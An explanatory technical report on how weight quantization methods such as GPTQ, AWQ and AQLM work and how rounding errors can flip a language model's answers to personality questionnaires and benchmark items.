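# How weight quantization changes language models' behaviour and their answers to personality questionnaires

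## What quantization is and how a model answers a questionnaire

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It reads the text so far, computes a probability for every piece of text that might come next, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the process. Most of that computation is multiplication and addition, and the numbers the program multiplies by are the model's weights, or parameters. Training sets the weights, and they don't change in ordinary use. Llama 3.1 8B, an openly published model from Meta, has about eight billion of them.

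Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits (two bytes), so a model with eight billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes. Quantization stores each weight as one of a small set of values, which takes fewer bits. At 4 bits per weight, the same model needs 4 gigabytes, and at 2 bits it needs 2. A model with 70 billion weights shrinks from 140 gigabytes to 35 at 4 bits and 17.5 at 2 bits.

Savings on this scale let people run large models on less hardware. *When Personality Meets Quantization* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that a 4-bit copy of Meta's 70-billion-weight model runs on a single A6000, a workstation graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory, while the 16-bit version typically needs four cards. Quantization can also make a model faster, because the processor has to fetch the weights from memory again for each new piece of text, and fewer bits mean less data to fetch.

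In this report, the original model is the 16-bit model before quantization, and a quantized copy is a low-bit version of it made by one method with one set of settings. The copy has the same structure and number of weights as the original, but nearly every weight differs slightly from the original's.

### Rounding and shared scales

The simplest way to make a quantized copy is to round every weight to the nearest value that the smaller format can hold. For example, a model might have four weights of 0.12, -0.47, 0.94 and -1.40. Four bits can encode 16 values, and a common scheme uses the whole numbers from -7 to 7 and leaves one code unused. The largest weight, ignoring its sign, is 1.40, and dividing it by 7 gives a step of 0.2. The method divides each weight by the step and stores the result, rounded to the nearest whole number. To use the weight later, the program multiplies the stored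 number by 0.2.

Two bits encode only four values, and the same scheme uses three of them: -1, 0 and 1. The step is now 1.4, so each weight becomes -1.4, 0 or 1.4.

| Original weight | Divided by 0.2 | Stored whole number | Weight at 4 bits | Weight with three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| -0.47 | -2.35 | -2 | -0.4 | 0 |
| 0.94 | 4.7 | 5 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| -1.40 | -7 | -7 | -1.4 | -1.4 |

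At 4 bits, no weight moves by more than 0.08. With three levels, two of the four weights move by almost 0.5, and the sum of the squared errors is about thirty times as large. If the model multiplies each weight by an input of 1 and adds up the results, the original weights give -0.81, the 4-bit weights give -0.6 and the three-level weights give 0. A real layer adds up thousands of such products. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, and the remaining error passes on to the next layer.

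The step depends on the largest weight, so one unusually large weight makes the rounding coarser for the others. Adding a fifth weight of 7.0 to the example raises the 4-bit step from 0.2 to 1.0, and the first two weights then both become 0. Most methods limit this damage by dividing the weights into groups and storing a separate step, called a scale, for each group. Smaller groups keep the steps finer but require more scales, which take up space. A 16-bit scale for every 128 weights adds an eighth of a bit per weight, and one for every 32 adds half a bit, so a "4-bit" model usually takes up slightly more than 4 bits per weight. Orr, Ribar and Luschi (2025), in *Optimal Formats for Weight Quantisation*, tested different group sizes on simulated weights and found 128 a good compromise.

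The levels can be unevenly spaced. Most weights in a trained network are close to zero, so a format can place more levels there and fewer at the extremes.

Rounding errors also differ in how much they matter. Orr and colleagues start from the model's output and ask how far the quantized copy's probabilities for the next piece of text have drifted from the original's. Their measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they separate. For small errors, and if one ignores interactions between weights, it comes to approximately

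½ × Σ fᵢ × (new weightᵢ − old weightᵢ)²

where fᵢ, the Fisher information, expresses how sensitive the output is to weight i. An error in a sensitive weight costs more than the same error elsewhere. From this Orr and colleagues derive a rule for spending bits: if one part of a network has four times the sensitivity of another, and weights of similar size, it should get one more bit per weight.

Someone who downloads a trained model can quantize it without training it again, often using calibration data, a sample of text on which the method measures and reduces its error. GPTQ, AWQ and AQLM, the methods used to make most of the quantized copies in the personality experiments, all quantize after training. The alternative is to train with quantization, so that the model learns weights that still work once rounded. According to Fu and colleagues, quantizing after training takes fewer resources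 but often loses more performance, while training with quantization requires a great deal of computing power and access to training data. Few people outside the large laboratories have either, which helps explain why most publicly available quantized copies were converted after training.

### From prompt to answer

People answer a personality questionnaire by rating how much they agree or disagree with each statement in a list. Researchers can give a language model the same statements as text. Fu and colleagues' prompt tells the model that it is completing a personality assessment, presents one statement, such as "You regularly make new friends", and lists seven options: A for "Agree", B for "Generally Agree", C for "Partially Agree", D for neither, and E, F and G for the matching degrees of disagreement. It then instructs the model to return a single letter.

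The model processes this text layer by layer and ends with a score for every token, the word or word fragment that it could produce next. Only seven of those scores matter here, the ones for the letters A to G. A formula named softmax turns them into probabilities:

probability of an option = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all seven options

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the seven values add up to one. The invented scores below show how a small error in the weights can affect the model's answer.

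| Option | Original: score | Original: probability | Quantized copy: score | Quantized copy: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00 | 14% | 2.05 | 15% |
| B | 3.10 | 42% | 2.95 | 37% |
| C | 2.90 | 35% | 3.00 | 38% |
| D | 1.00 | 5% | 1.10 | 6% |
| E | 0.20 | 2% | 0.20 | 2% |
| F | -0.50 | 1% | -0.40 | 1% |
| G | -1.00 | 1% | -1.00 | 1% |

There are two usual ways to turn the probabilities into a letter. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable option, so the original model answers B and the quantized copy answers C. An item on which the copy gives a different answer from the original is called an answer flip. This one happened because the original's answer margin, the gap in score between its highest-scoring option and the next best, was only 0.2. If B had led by 3 points, the same disturbance would have changed the scores but not the answer.

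Sampling instead draws an option at random according to the probabilities. The original model would then answer B in about 42 runs out of 100 and C in about 35, and the quantized copy would give nearly the same counts. Comparing one answer from each model shows very little, because the original model's answers often vary between runs. The rate at which they vary is the noise floor. A study that uses sampling has to measure it before attributing a difference to quantization.

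Earlier work let models write longer replies by sampling, so the results depended on the random seed and on settings such as temperature, which flattens or sharpens the probabilities. Fu and colleagues chose greedy decoding to remove this source of variation. However, greedy decoding gives the same letter whether its probability is slightly or far above those of the other options.

The prompt can also begin with an instruction to adopt a personality, which is then called the model's assigned personality. Answers given without such an instruction are the model's default answers.

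### The Big Five and MBTI-style tests

Most academic research on personality uses the Big Five, which describes a person by five traits: openness (curiosity and interest in new ideas), conscientiousness (self-control and diligence), extraversion (sociability and energy), agreeableness (kindness and willingness to cooperate) and neuroticism (proneness to anxiety and low mood). Psychologists identified these traits by studying which descriptions tend to go together. For example, people described as hard-working are also more likely to be described as prepared and less likely to be described as messy, so these words belong to one trait. Each trait is a continuous scale, and most people score in the middle.

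The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI) instead sorts people on four either-or preferences: extraversion or introversion (E or I), sensing or intuition (S or N), thinking or feeling (T or F), and judging or perceiving (J or P). Combining one letter from each pair gives 16 types, such as ENFJ. According to The Myers-Briggs Company, which publishes the test, the two sides of a pair differ in kind, not in amount. Katharine Cook Briggs and her daughter Isabel Briggs Myers based the test on the psychiatrist Carl Jung's theory of psychological types.

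The official Myers-Briggs test is a commercial product. According to the reference publisher Salem Press, the standard version has 93 items, each with two choices. People take it through a certified practitioner or on The Myers-Briggs Company's own site. The company requires a session or online process in which respondents decide whether the result fits them, and it rules out using the test to select job candidates.

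Language-model studies often use a different test and call it the MBTI. The 60 statements that Fu and colleagues call the standardized MBTI questionnaire come from the free website 16personalities.com, whose operator, 16Personalities, says its test is not the MBTI. The organisation kept the four letters because people know them, but replaced Jung's theory with a reworked version of the Big Five. Respondents get a percentage on each of five scales. The fifth, which the official MBTI lacks, runs from assertive to turbulent, covers self-confidence and sensitivity to stress, and adds -A or -T to the four letters. Eleven of the 60 statements belong to this scale, but Fu and colleagues' scoring rule produces only the first four letters, so the result does not reflect those eleven answers.

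Each answer is scored from +3 for "Agree" and +2 for "Generally Agree" down to -3 for "Disagree". Some statements are reverse-worded, so agreement counts for the opposite side. Agreeing that "You regularly make new friends" adds to extraversion, while agreeing that one rarely approaches new people at social events subtracts from it. The scores for the twelve statements on extraversion and introversion add up to a total between -36 and +36. A positive total yields E, and a negative one yields I.

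Questionnaires include reverse-worded items so that acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, is not mistaken for a trait. This works fully only if each scale has equal numbers of items worded in each direction, and this questionnaire's scales do not. Going by the plain meaning of the statements, agreement supports E in seven items and I in five, N in seven and S in five, F in eight and T in five, and J in seven and P in five. A respondent who chose "Agree" sixty times without reading would score +6, +6, +9 and +6 on these scales and be classified as an ENFJ.

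### Reliability, validity and the objection to types

Psychologists judge a test by its reliability and validity. A reliable test gives the same result when someone repeats or rewords it. 16Personalities reports that when 2,900 people retook its test after five to seven months, their two sets of scores correlated at between 0.74 and 0.83, depending on the scale (1 would mean perfect agreement in ranking). A valid test measures what it claims to measure, and one sign of this is that its scores predict behaviour. Conscientiousness scores, for example, predict job performance, which is evidence that the scale measures more than a habit of ticking certain boxes.

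A test can be reliable without being valid. A model under greedy decoding returns the same letter to the same prompt every time, but that consistency alone does not establish what the letter means.

The main complaint about types concerns people near the dividing line. People who total +1 and -1 on the extraversion statements have given almost the same answers but get different letters, while people who total +1 and +36 get the same letter. 16Personalities' *Our Framework* concedes that any type-based theory has this problem, but the site still assigns types because people find them easier to remember than percentages.

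The Myers-Briggs Company's retest figures for the official MBTI show the effect. Each of the four scales correlates above 0.80 with itself over periods of up to 15 weeks, but only about half of respondents get the same four letters a second time. The company responds that this is eight times the rate expected by chance, that about 90 percent of people keep at least three letters, and that the letter that changes is usually the one on which the person's preference was least clear. The last point is a fair defence of the scales, but critics also use it to argue against the letters.

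Sorting people into types discards information, which seems to make predictions less accurate. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that offers its own personality test online, asked roughly 3,500 users about 30 life outcomes and found that Big Five scores predicted those outcomes twice as accurately as its MBTI-style test. Because the organisation tested its own users with its own version of each test, the result is weak evidence about the official MBTI. The scales of the two systems overlap, although neuroticism has no MBTI counterpart. The Myers-Briggs Company cites a meta-analysis of seven studies in which the two extraversion scales correlated at 0.79 after correction for measurement error, and thinking–feeling correlated with agreeableness at 0.42.

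Quantization can flip a dozen of a model's answers without changing any of the four letters in its type, so an unchanged type is weak evidence that the answers are unchanged. One flipped answer can also change a letter if the original model's total for that letter was close to the dividing line at zero.

Researchers can test whether compression changes the answers with the questionnaire alone, by giving it to the original model and the quantized copy and comparing the results with the noise floor. To learn whether the answers predict behaviour, they have to observe what the model does in conversations and tasks. A copy could match the original on all 60 statements and still behave differently, or differ on many of them and behave the same. Fu and colleagues assume that the answers do predict behaviour when they call the default answers the model's "intrinsic personality disposition".

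## How GPTQ, AWQ and AQLM choose low-bit weights

GPTQ, AWQ and AQLM search for low-bit weights that give nearly the same results as the original weights when multiplied by the model's inputs, because the model's answers depend on those results. Rounding each weight to the nearest available value keeps the weights themselves as close as possible to the originals, but a different choice of low-bit weights often brings the results closer.

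### The shared objective

Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices, or tables of numbers. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by one such matrix. Each row of weights produces one output, the sum of every input times its weight. Call the original matrix W, the quantized one Ŵ, and the inputs that reach the layer while the model reads the calibration data X. The aim is to find the Ŵ that minimises

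‖WX − ŴX‖²

which is the difference between the layer's outputs before and after quantization, squared and added up over all outputs and all the calibration text. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, use this formula, and so do Egiazarian, Panferov and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Compression of Large Language Models via Additive Quantization*, which introduced AQLM. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, leave out the square, which makes no difference to which weights come out best.

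For a single row, the same quantity can take a more revealing form. If dᵢ is the rounding error in weight i, the squared output error is

Σᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ dᵢ dⱼ

where Hᵢⱼ is the product of inputs i and j, added up over the calibration text. When i and j are the same, H measures how large that input tends to be, so an error in a weight costs more if the weight multiplies large inputs. AWQ relies on this. When i and j differ, H is large if the two inputs tend to be large together and with the same sign. Errors in opposite directions in those two weights then mostly cancel, and GPTQ takes advantage of that.

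### GPTQ: rounding in order and compensating

GPTQ rounds the weights in a row one at a time. After rounding each weight, it adjusts the remaining weights to offset as much of the error as possible, then rounds the next one from its adjusted value.

Suppose a row has two weights, 0.6 and 0.7, which have to become whole numbers, and that

H = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]

so the two inputs are equally large and usually move together. Rounding each weight independently gives (1, 1). Both weights have gone up, by 0.4 and 0.3, and the errors reinforce each other. The squared output error is 0.4² + 0.3² + 2 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.442.

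GPTQ also rounds the first weight to 1, which makes the output too high whenever the first input is positive. Since the second input is usually positive at the same time, lowering the second weight removes most of the excess. The best reduction is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, which takes the second weight from 0.7 to 0.38, which then rounds to 0. The resulting weights, (1, 0), have an error of 0.4² + 0.7² − 2 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.202. This is less than half the error of independent rounding, even though the second weight ends up much further from its original value than it does with independent rounding.

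With more than two weights, the adjustment to the remaining ones is

−(weight q − rounded weight q) / [H⁻¹]qq × column q of H⁻¹

where q is the weight that GPTQ has just rounded and H⁻¹ is the inverse of H. Apart from a factor of two, which cancels here, H is the Hessian of the layer's error, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how fast the error grows in each direction.

The example is small enough to check every reasonable candidate:

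| Rounded weights | Squared output error |
|---|---|
| (1, 1), independent rounding | 0.442 |
| (1, 0), GPTQ from the first weight | 0.202 |
| (0, 1), GPTQ from the second weight | 0.162 |
| (0, 0) | 1.522 |

The compensated answer is better than plain rounding, but rounding the weights in a different order would give a better one. An earlier method, Optimal Brain Quantization, rounds the weight that adds the least error at each step. Here it would start with 0.7 and find the best pair. Frantar and colleagues found that on large layers, choosing the order this way gains little over a fixed order. A fixed order also needs far less computation. H depends only on the inputs, so if every row rounds its weights in the same order, all rows can share the same inverse matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, this cuts the work by a factor of about 4,000. With further changes to suit graphics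 processors and limit numerical errors, GPTQ could quantize a model with 175 billion weights to 3 or 4 bits in about four hours on a single processor.

The outputs that a layer can produce with whole-number weights form a lattice, a regular grid of points that may be slanted. The task is to find the grid point closest to the original output. *The Lattice Geometry of Neural Network Quantization* (2025) and *The Geometry of LLM Quantization* (2025) show that GPTQ is equivalent to a method László Babai published for this problem in 1986, except that the two process the weights in a different order. The second paper uses this equivalence to explain why GPTQ has a smaller worst-case error than plain rounding. Babai's method finds a nearby grid point but not always the nearest, and in the example GPTQ missed the nearest one.

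All of this holds for inputs that resemble the calibration data. If both inputs in the example are 1, the original weights give 1.3, plain rounding gives 2 and GPTQ gives 1, so GPTQ is closer. But if an unusual prompt makes the first input 1 and the second −1, the original weights give −0.1, plain rounding gives 0 and GPTQ gives 1. GPTQ is further off in this case because its compensation relied on the two inputs moving together.

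Lin and colleagues object that GPTQ can overfit its calibration data and distort what the model does on other kinds of text. They were promoting a rival method, but the arithmetic supports their concern in principle. A GPTQ copy should stay closest to the original model on text like its calibration text, and a personality statement followed by seven lettered options may not be much like that text. How much this matters in a real layer, with thousands of weights and a varied calibration sample, has to be measured.

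### AWQ: protecting the weights that multiply large inputs

AWQ stands for activation-aware weight quantization. Activations are the numbers that one layer outputs and the next layer takes as inputs. A channel is all the weights in a matrix that multiply the same input.

Lin and colleagues first experimented on OPT-6.7B, an older open model from Meta. They quantized it to 3 bits but left a small share of its channels at 16 bits, then measured its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Lower scores are better, and a model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one in ten would score 10.

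| Version of OPT-6.7B | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Original | 10.86 |
| 3 bits, plain rounding | 23.54 |
| Same, but 1% of channels at 16 bits, chosen at random | 24.23 |
| Same, chosen for their large weights | 22.37 |
| Same, chosen for their large activations | 11.39 |

Protecting the channels with the largest activations removed nearly all the damage, while protecting those with the largest weights barely helped. We would expect this from the shared objective, because the output error from each weight is its rounding error times its input.

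Mixing 16-bit and 3-bit weights in one matrix is inefficient on hardware, so AWQ protects the important channels by scaling. It multiplies a channel's weights by a number s greater than 1 before rounding and divides the matching input by s. These two operations would cancel exactly if the weights were not rounded. The step between rounding levels usually stays the same, because it depends on the largest weight in the group and the scaled weight is rarely the largest. The rounding error therefore stays about the same size on average, and dividing the input by s shrinks its effect on the output.

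In the rounding example in the previous section, the step was 0.2 and the weight −0.47 became −0.4. If that weight's input is 10, the output is −4.0 instead of −4.7, an error of 0.7. With s = 2, the weight doubles to −0.94, which rounds to −1.0, and the input halves to 5. The output is then −5.0, an error of 0.3.

Too much scaling does harm, because a scaled weight can become the largest in its group and make the step coarser for the others. When Lin and colleagues scaled the most important 1 percent of channels in OPT-6.7B, perplexity fell to 11.92 with a scale of 2 but rose to 12.36 with a scale of 4, which changed the step in about a fifth of cases. AWQ therefore sets each channel's scale to its average activation raised to a power between 0 and 1. It tries several powers and keeps the one with the smallest output error. This lowered perplexity to 11.39, as good as keeping 1 percent of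 the channels at 16 bits.

AWQ relies on the calibration data much less than GPTQ does, so it is less likely to overfit. It uses the data only to measure the average size of each input and to compare candidate powers for its scaling factors. But it favours inputs that are large on average, so an input that is normally small and becomes large only in one kind of conversation would get little protection from rounding error.

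### AQLM and PV-Tuning: storing weights in groups

GPTQ and AWQ store one small number per weight, which leaves both methods little room for improvement at 2 bits. AQLM instead splits each row of weights into groups of, say, eight consecutive weights and keeps a codebook, which is a list of eight-number vectors. For each group, it stores only a code that gives the position of one vector in the list. The program looks up that vector when it needs the weights. If the codebook has 65,536 entries, each code takes 16 bits, or 2 bits for each of the eight weights.

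Ordinary 2-bit rounding also allows 65,536 (4⁸) combinations for eight weights, because each weight can take four values. These combinations form a regular grid, and many of them hardly ever occur. AQLM learns its 65,536 vectors, so it can place them where the layer's groups of weights lie.

The method is called additive because a group of weights can have several codes, each from a different codebook, and the program adds up the corresponding vectors. M codes of B bits for a group of g weights take M × B / g bits per weight. Two 8-bit codes for eight weights take 2 bits per weight, the same as one 16-bit code, but need only 512 stored vectors instead of 65,536. Egiazarian and colleagues found the two-code version faster and slightly less accurate.

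The codebooks also take up space. Each layer has its own, and a codebook of 65,536 vectors, each containing eight 16-bit numbers, occupies a megabyte. Bigger models have more weights per layer, so their codebooks add fewer bits per weight. The same setting uses 2.29 bits per weight in the 7-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2 and 2.07 in the 70-billion-weight version.

AQLM first clusters similar groups of weights and uses the centre of each cluster as a codebook vector. It then alternates between two steps that both reduce the layer objective given above. In the first, it holds the codebooks fixed, tries replacing codes one at a time and keeps the few best combinations. In the second, it holds the codes fixed and adjusts the codebook vectors. Finally, it adjusts the codebooks again for each block of the model (four to eight linear layers) to bring the whole block's output closer to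 the original's. This last stage matters most at 2 bits, where errors in different layers are large enough to interact.

The 7-billion-weight Llama 2 has a perplexity of 5.12 on a standard sample of Wikipedia text (lower is better). AQLM raises it to 6.59 at 2.02 bits per weight, while GPTQ raises it to 8.06 even at 3 bits.

AQLM's fine-tuning adjusts the codebooks but not the codes. *PV-Tuning* (Malinovskii, Mazur and colleagues, 2024) updates both. Ordinary training changes each number by a tiny amount, but a code can only jump from one codebook entry to another, and the change training calculates is usually too small to reach another entry. PV-Tuning therefore moves only the small share of codes for which this change is largest, and moves them in bigger steps. Then it adjusts the codebooks and repeats. It also works with GPTQ's format, where the codes are the stored whole numbers and the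 scales take the place of codebooks.

Perplexity for the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 shows what each stage adds:

| Fine-tuning of the whole model | GPTQ, 2.14 bits | AQLM, 2.01 bits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3290 | 7.38 |
| Scales or codebooks only | 16.77 | 6.69 |
| PV-Tuning | 8.49 | 6.13 |

A model with a perplexity of 3290 has stopped working, so a 2-bit GPTQ copy and a 2-bit AQLM copy are very different. The number of bits alone is a poor guide to how much quantization has changed a model.

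PV-Tuning also replaces the objective of matching layer outputs. It can instead minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model's next-token probabilities and the quantized copy's, the measure that Orr and colleagues used to judge formats. These probabilities determine what text the model writes more directly than layer outputs do. The computation takes much longer, however. The longest run by Malinovskii and colleagues needed two days on eight graphics processors to beat the earlier methods and eight days to finish.

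### NF4, HQQ, Q8_0 and Q4_0

Several widely available quantization methods need no calibration data. They are designed to keep the weights close to their original values and don't use the layer's outputs.

*QLoRA* (2023) introduced NF4, which has 16 unevenly spaced levels. They are placed so that each would represent about the same number of weights if the weights followed a normal distribution (a bell curve). NF4 usually uses one scale for each group of 64 weights (*Fast NF4 Dequantization Kernels for Large Language Model Inference*, 2026). *Learning from Students* (Dotzel, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined 30 networks and found that most have more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce, so NF4's levels are not quite in the best places.

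*Half-Quadratic Quantization of Large Machine Learning Models*, by Badri and Shaji, introduces HQQ. This method adjusts the quantization settings to bring the stored weights close to the originals, using a measure of error that tolerates a few large errors. It takes only about four minutes to quantize a model with 70 billion weights.

Q8_0 and Q4_0 are formats from llama.cpp, a program that runs language models on ordinary computers. Both are close to the plain rounding described in the previous section. Q8_0 stores each weight in 8 bits and Q4_0 in 4, and both use one 16-bit scale for every 32 weights. *Inference performance evaluation for LLMs on edge devices* (2025) describes Q8_0 as almost indistinguishable from 16-bit weights.

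Most of these methods were still in use in 2026. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, describe 4-bit methods that quantize only the weights, including GPTQ and AWQ, as standard practice. Researchers still compare new methods with GPTQ, as *G²PTQ* (2026) does, and Hugging Face supports HQQ in its library for running open models. Shewale and colleagues also point out that "4-bit" can refer to different formats in reports of experiments. When a user asks for 4 bits, the common library bitsandbytes defaults to FP4 and uses NF4 only if the user selects it, and the two formats can affect the same model quite differently.

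*Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026) classes Q4_0 and Q8_0 as classic or legacy llama.cpp formats. It contrasts them with the newer K-quants, such as Q4_K_M, which group weights into blocks of 256 with separate scales for the smaller blocks inside. Q8_0 is still a common reference for high quality. According to *Llamas on the Web* (2026), llama.cpp also supports MXFP4 and NVFP4, two 4-bit formats designed for hardware to use directly, and its quantization tools have adopted techniques from GPTQ and AWQ.

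AQLM is a more specialized method because it targets 2 to 3 bits per weight, while most everyday use is at 4 or more. In 2024, Malinovskii and colleagues named it as one of the two most accurate methods for a given compressed model size.

### When an answer flips

All these methods leave some error, which shifts the scores of a model's answer options. Suppose a model scores option A higher than option B by m, and quantization changes that gap by e. The new gap is m + e, so the answer flips to B when e is less than −m.

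If there are two options, A and B, and A's logit is 0.1 higher, softmax gives A a probability of 52.5 percent and B 47.5 percent. A shift of −0.3 changes the gap between the logits to −0.2, so B leads by 55 percent to 45. If the gap starts at 5, the same shift lowers A's probability only from 99.3 percent to 99.1 percent.

To turn this into a rate, one needs to know how large the shifts tend to be. Shewale and colleagues treat them as random noise around zero that follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The probability of a flip is then

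Φ(−|m| / σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. If σ is 0.3, the formula gives the following:

| Original gap | Original probability of A | Probability of a flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 5% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.04% |
| 5 | 99.3% | practically zero |

Even without a normal distribution, an answer can flip only if the shift is at least as large as the gap. So, for any threshold, the share of flipped answers cannot exceed the share of answers with gaps below the threshold plus the share with shifts above it. *When Does Low-Bit Quantization Preserve the Decisions of Vector Search?* (2026) proves a bound of this kind for search systems that compare compressed lists of numbers, without assuming anything about how the errors behave. If most answers were close calls, even an accurate copy can flip many of them, whereas a crude copy can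 flip none if all the gaps were wide.

Shewale and colleagues tested their formula on reward models, which score the quality of replies to help train other models. The gap here is the difference between two replies' scores. In each of 30 combinations of model and 4-bit method, 89 to 100 percent of the flips occurred where the original gap was less than 2σ. The formula overestimated the total number of flips in all 30, typically by 20 to 45 percent. It also helps to explain why small models are more fragile. In one family, the gap was less than 2σ in 25 percent of decisions for a model with 0.6 billion weights, but in only 7 percent for a model with 8 billion.

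The formula was less accurate for three ordinary chat models that had to choose the better of two replies by answering "A" or "B". It underestimated the flips in two of six cases. In the worst case, it predicted that 23.6 percent of answers would flip, but 37.6 percent did, because answers flipped at gaps of three to five times σ. This matters for personality questionnaires, which models also answer by choosing a letter. A small gap there still suggests that an answer may flip, but the formula does not reliably predict how many will.

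*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) also found that flips were concentrated in questions where the model's preference was weak. The reference version of a decision model named Clef-flash gave its preferred answer a probability below 0.7 on 16 percent of the questions. Those questions accounted for all the flips under Q8_0, 90 percent under Q4_K_M and 86 percent under NVFP4. NVFP4 still flipped the answers to 11 of the 18,125 questions on which the reference was at least 90 percent confident.

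A model's scores for possible answers can also shift a good deal without changing the answer it gives. *BEFORE THE FLIP* (2026) used yes-or-no questions about images and found that 4-bit weights shifted the gap between the "yes" and "no" scores more than 8-bit weights did, although only 265 of 9,000 answers changed.

### Why attitude items may be more fragile

A model that knows the answer to an easy factual question gives the one right option most of the probability. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) measured this on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. The 70-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model's first choice led its second by an average of 76 percentage points when the model was right and 43 when it was wrong. They also found that answers with small leads changed more often after quantization, and that harder benchmarks generally had more flips.

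A personality item has no right answer, and its neighbouring options are close in meaning. A model that leans mildly towards agreement may therefore give "Generally Agree" and "Partially Agree" similar probabilities. In the invented example in the previous section, the lead was only 7 points. If real leads are often that small, quantization should change questionnaire answers more often than answers to easy factual questions. Some attitude items may have wide leads, though. Training could give a model a very firm answer to a statement about honesty, for example, while an obscure factual question may leave it close to guessing.

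More flips would not necessarily change the personality score, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. Even if every answer on the 60-statement test that Fu and colleagues used moved one step towards agreement, the reverse-worded statements would offset most of the change, and the totals for E, N, F and J would rise by only 2, 2, 3 and 2 points. If this argument is right, single answers should change more often than trait scores, and the four-letter type should change least often.

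### What the objective leaves out

The formula ‖WX − ŴX‖² measures the size of the error in a layer's output, regardless of its direction or its effect on conduct such as honesty, agreeableness or refusals. In the last step, the model computes each option's score as the dot product of its internal state and a vector for that option. If quantization changes the state by δ, and the vectors for A and B are u and v, the gap between their scores changes by (u − v) · δ. Two quantized copies with identical layer errors can therefore answer differently, because one δ may raise both scores equally and leave the answer unchanged, while another of the same size shifts the gap towards B.

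PV-Tuning directly adjusts the quantized model to match the original's next-token probabilities. If these matched on every prompt, the two models would behave identically, and the objective would need no separate term for behaviour. But PV-Tuning reduces the average difference over sample text without eliminating it. That average can be small even when the probabilities change greatly on a few unusual prompts, and it gives a rare but important refusal no more weight than any other piece of text.

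Small differences also build up in long replies. If a quantized copy had a 1 percent chance of choosing a different token from the original at each step, independently of the other steps, it would reproduce a 200-token reply exactly only about 13 percent of the time. After the first difference, the two models are continuing different texts. Many of these differences will be harmless changes of wording, and the calculation doesn't distinguish them from changes in behaviour.

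According to the theory, the answers most at risk are those with small gaps, on prompts unlike the calibration data, in small models at low bit widths. The theory gives no reason to expect a quantized copy to be more or less agreeable than the original.

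## Benchmark comparisons of quantized and original models

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. To measure how much quantization degrades a model, researchers usually give the same benchmark to the original model and the quantized copy, then compare the scores.

### Accuracy by model size and method

*Exploring the Trade-Offs*, which Lee, Park and colleagues presented at the AI conference IJCAI in 2025, is one of the widest comparisons of this kind. They quantized twelve models trained to follow instructions, with 1 billion to 405 billion weights, using GPTQ, AWQ, FP8 and SmoothQuant. FP8 and SmoothQuant round both weights and activations to 8 bits, while GPTQ and AWQ leave the activations at 16 bits. The thirteen datasets cover knowledge, common sense, mathematics, instruction following, common falsehoods and conversation.

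The table gives the average score on six older tests for five of Meta's Llama models. Where it gives two GPTQ figures, Lee and colleagues used two different programs to make the quantized copies.

| Weights | Original | FP8, 8 bits | AWQ, 4 bits | GPTQ, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 47.8 | 47.7 | 42.1 | 37.7 |
| 3 billion | 61.5 | 61.1 | 59.8 | 59.6 |
| 8 billion | 69.2 | 69.4 | 67.4 | 68.0 and 66.9 |
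| 70 billion | 78.8 | 78.6 | 78.7 | 78.5 and 78.5 |
| 405 billion | 81.9 | 82.2 | 82.2 | 81.8 |

FP8 quantization barely changed the scores. At 4 bits, the smallest model's average score fell by 6 to 10 points, while the average for the model with 70 billion weights fell by less than half a point. The smallest model lost much more in mathematics, where its score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, fell from 33.4 percent to 18.0 percent with AWQ and 8.0 percent with GPTQ.

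The last row is less reliable than the others because Lee and colleagues did not measure the original 405-billion-weight model's scores themselves. Testing it would have taken more than 30 days. The FP8, AWQ and GPTQ copies all scored 1.7 to 1.9 points above the original's listed score on the exam benchmark MMLU, probably because of a difference in how the test was run.

AWQ outperformed GPTQ in most of Lee and colleagues' comparisons, and by a wide margin in the smallest model, but their tables do not support their conclusion that it did so consistently. For the model with 8 billion weights, the AWQ score lies between the scores from two GPTQ programs, so the choice of program mattered more than the choice of method. GPTQ also scored slightly higher than AWQ on these six tests for Llama 3.3 70B, a newer model.

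Instruction following declined more than most other abilities. IFEval tests whether a model's replies follow explicit instructions, for example about length or format. Nineteen of the twenty 4-bit Llama copies that Lee and colleagues tested scored below their originals, typically by about 3 points. The smallest model dropped from 41.6 to 31.2 under AWQ and to 25.6 under GPTQ. The AWQ copy of the largest model lost 28.7 points, but it stayed within 1.4 points of the original on the other five tests in the same group. A fault in that copy or run therefore seems more likely than a general weakness of AWQ.

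Lee and colleagues also name hallucination detection as a weak point, which they measure with TruthfulQA, a test of whether models prefer true answers to popular falsehoods. Nineteen of the twenty 4-bit copies scored lower on this test too, but typically by only about 1 point. As evidence, Lee and colleagues note that the original 7-billion-weight Llama 2 scored higher than a 4-bit copy of the 13-billion-weight version on both IFEval and TruthfulQA. Quantization reversed the order only on IFEval, however, because the smaller original already scored higher than the larger one on TruthfulQA, by 45.3 to 44.0.

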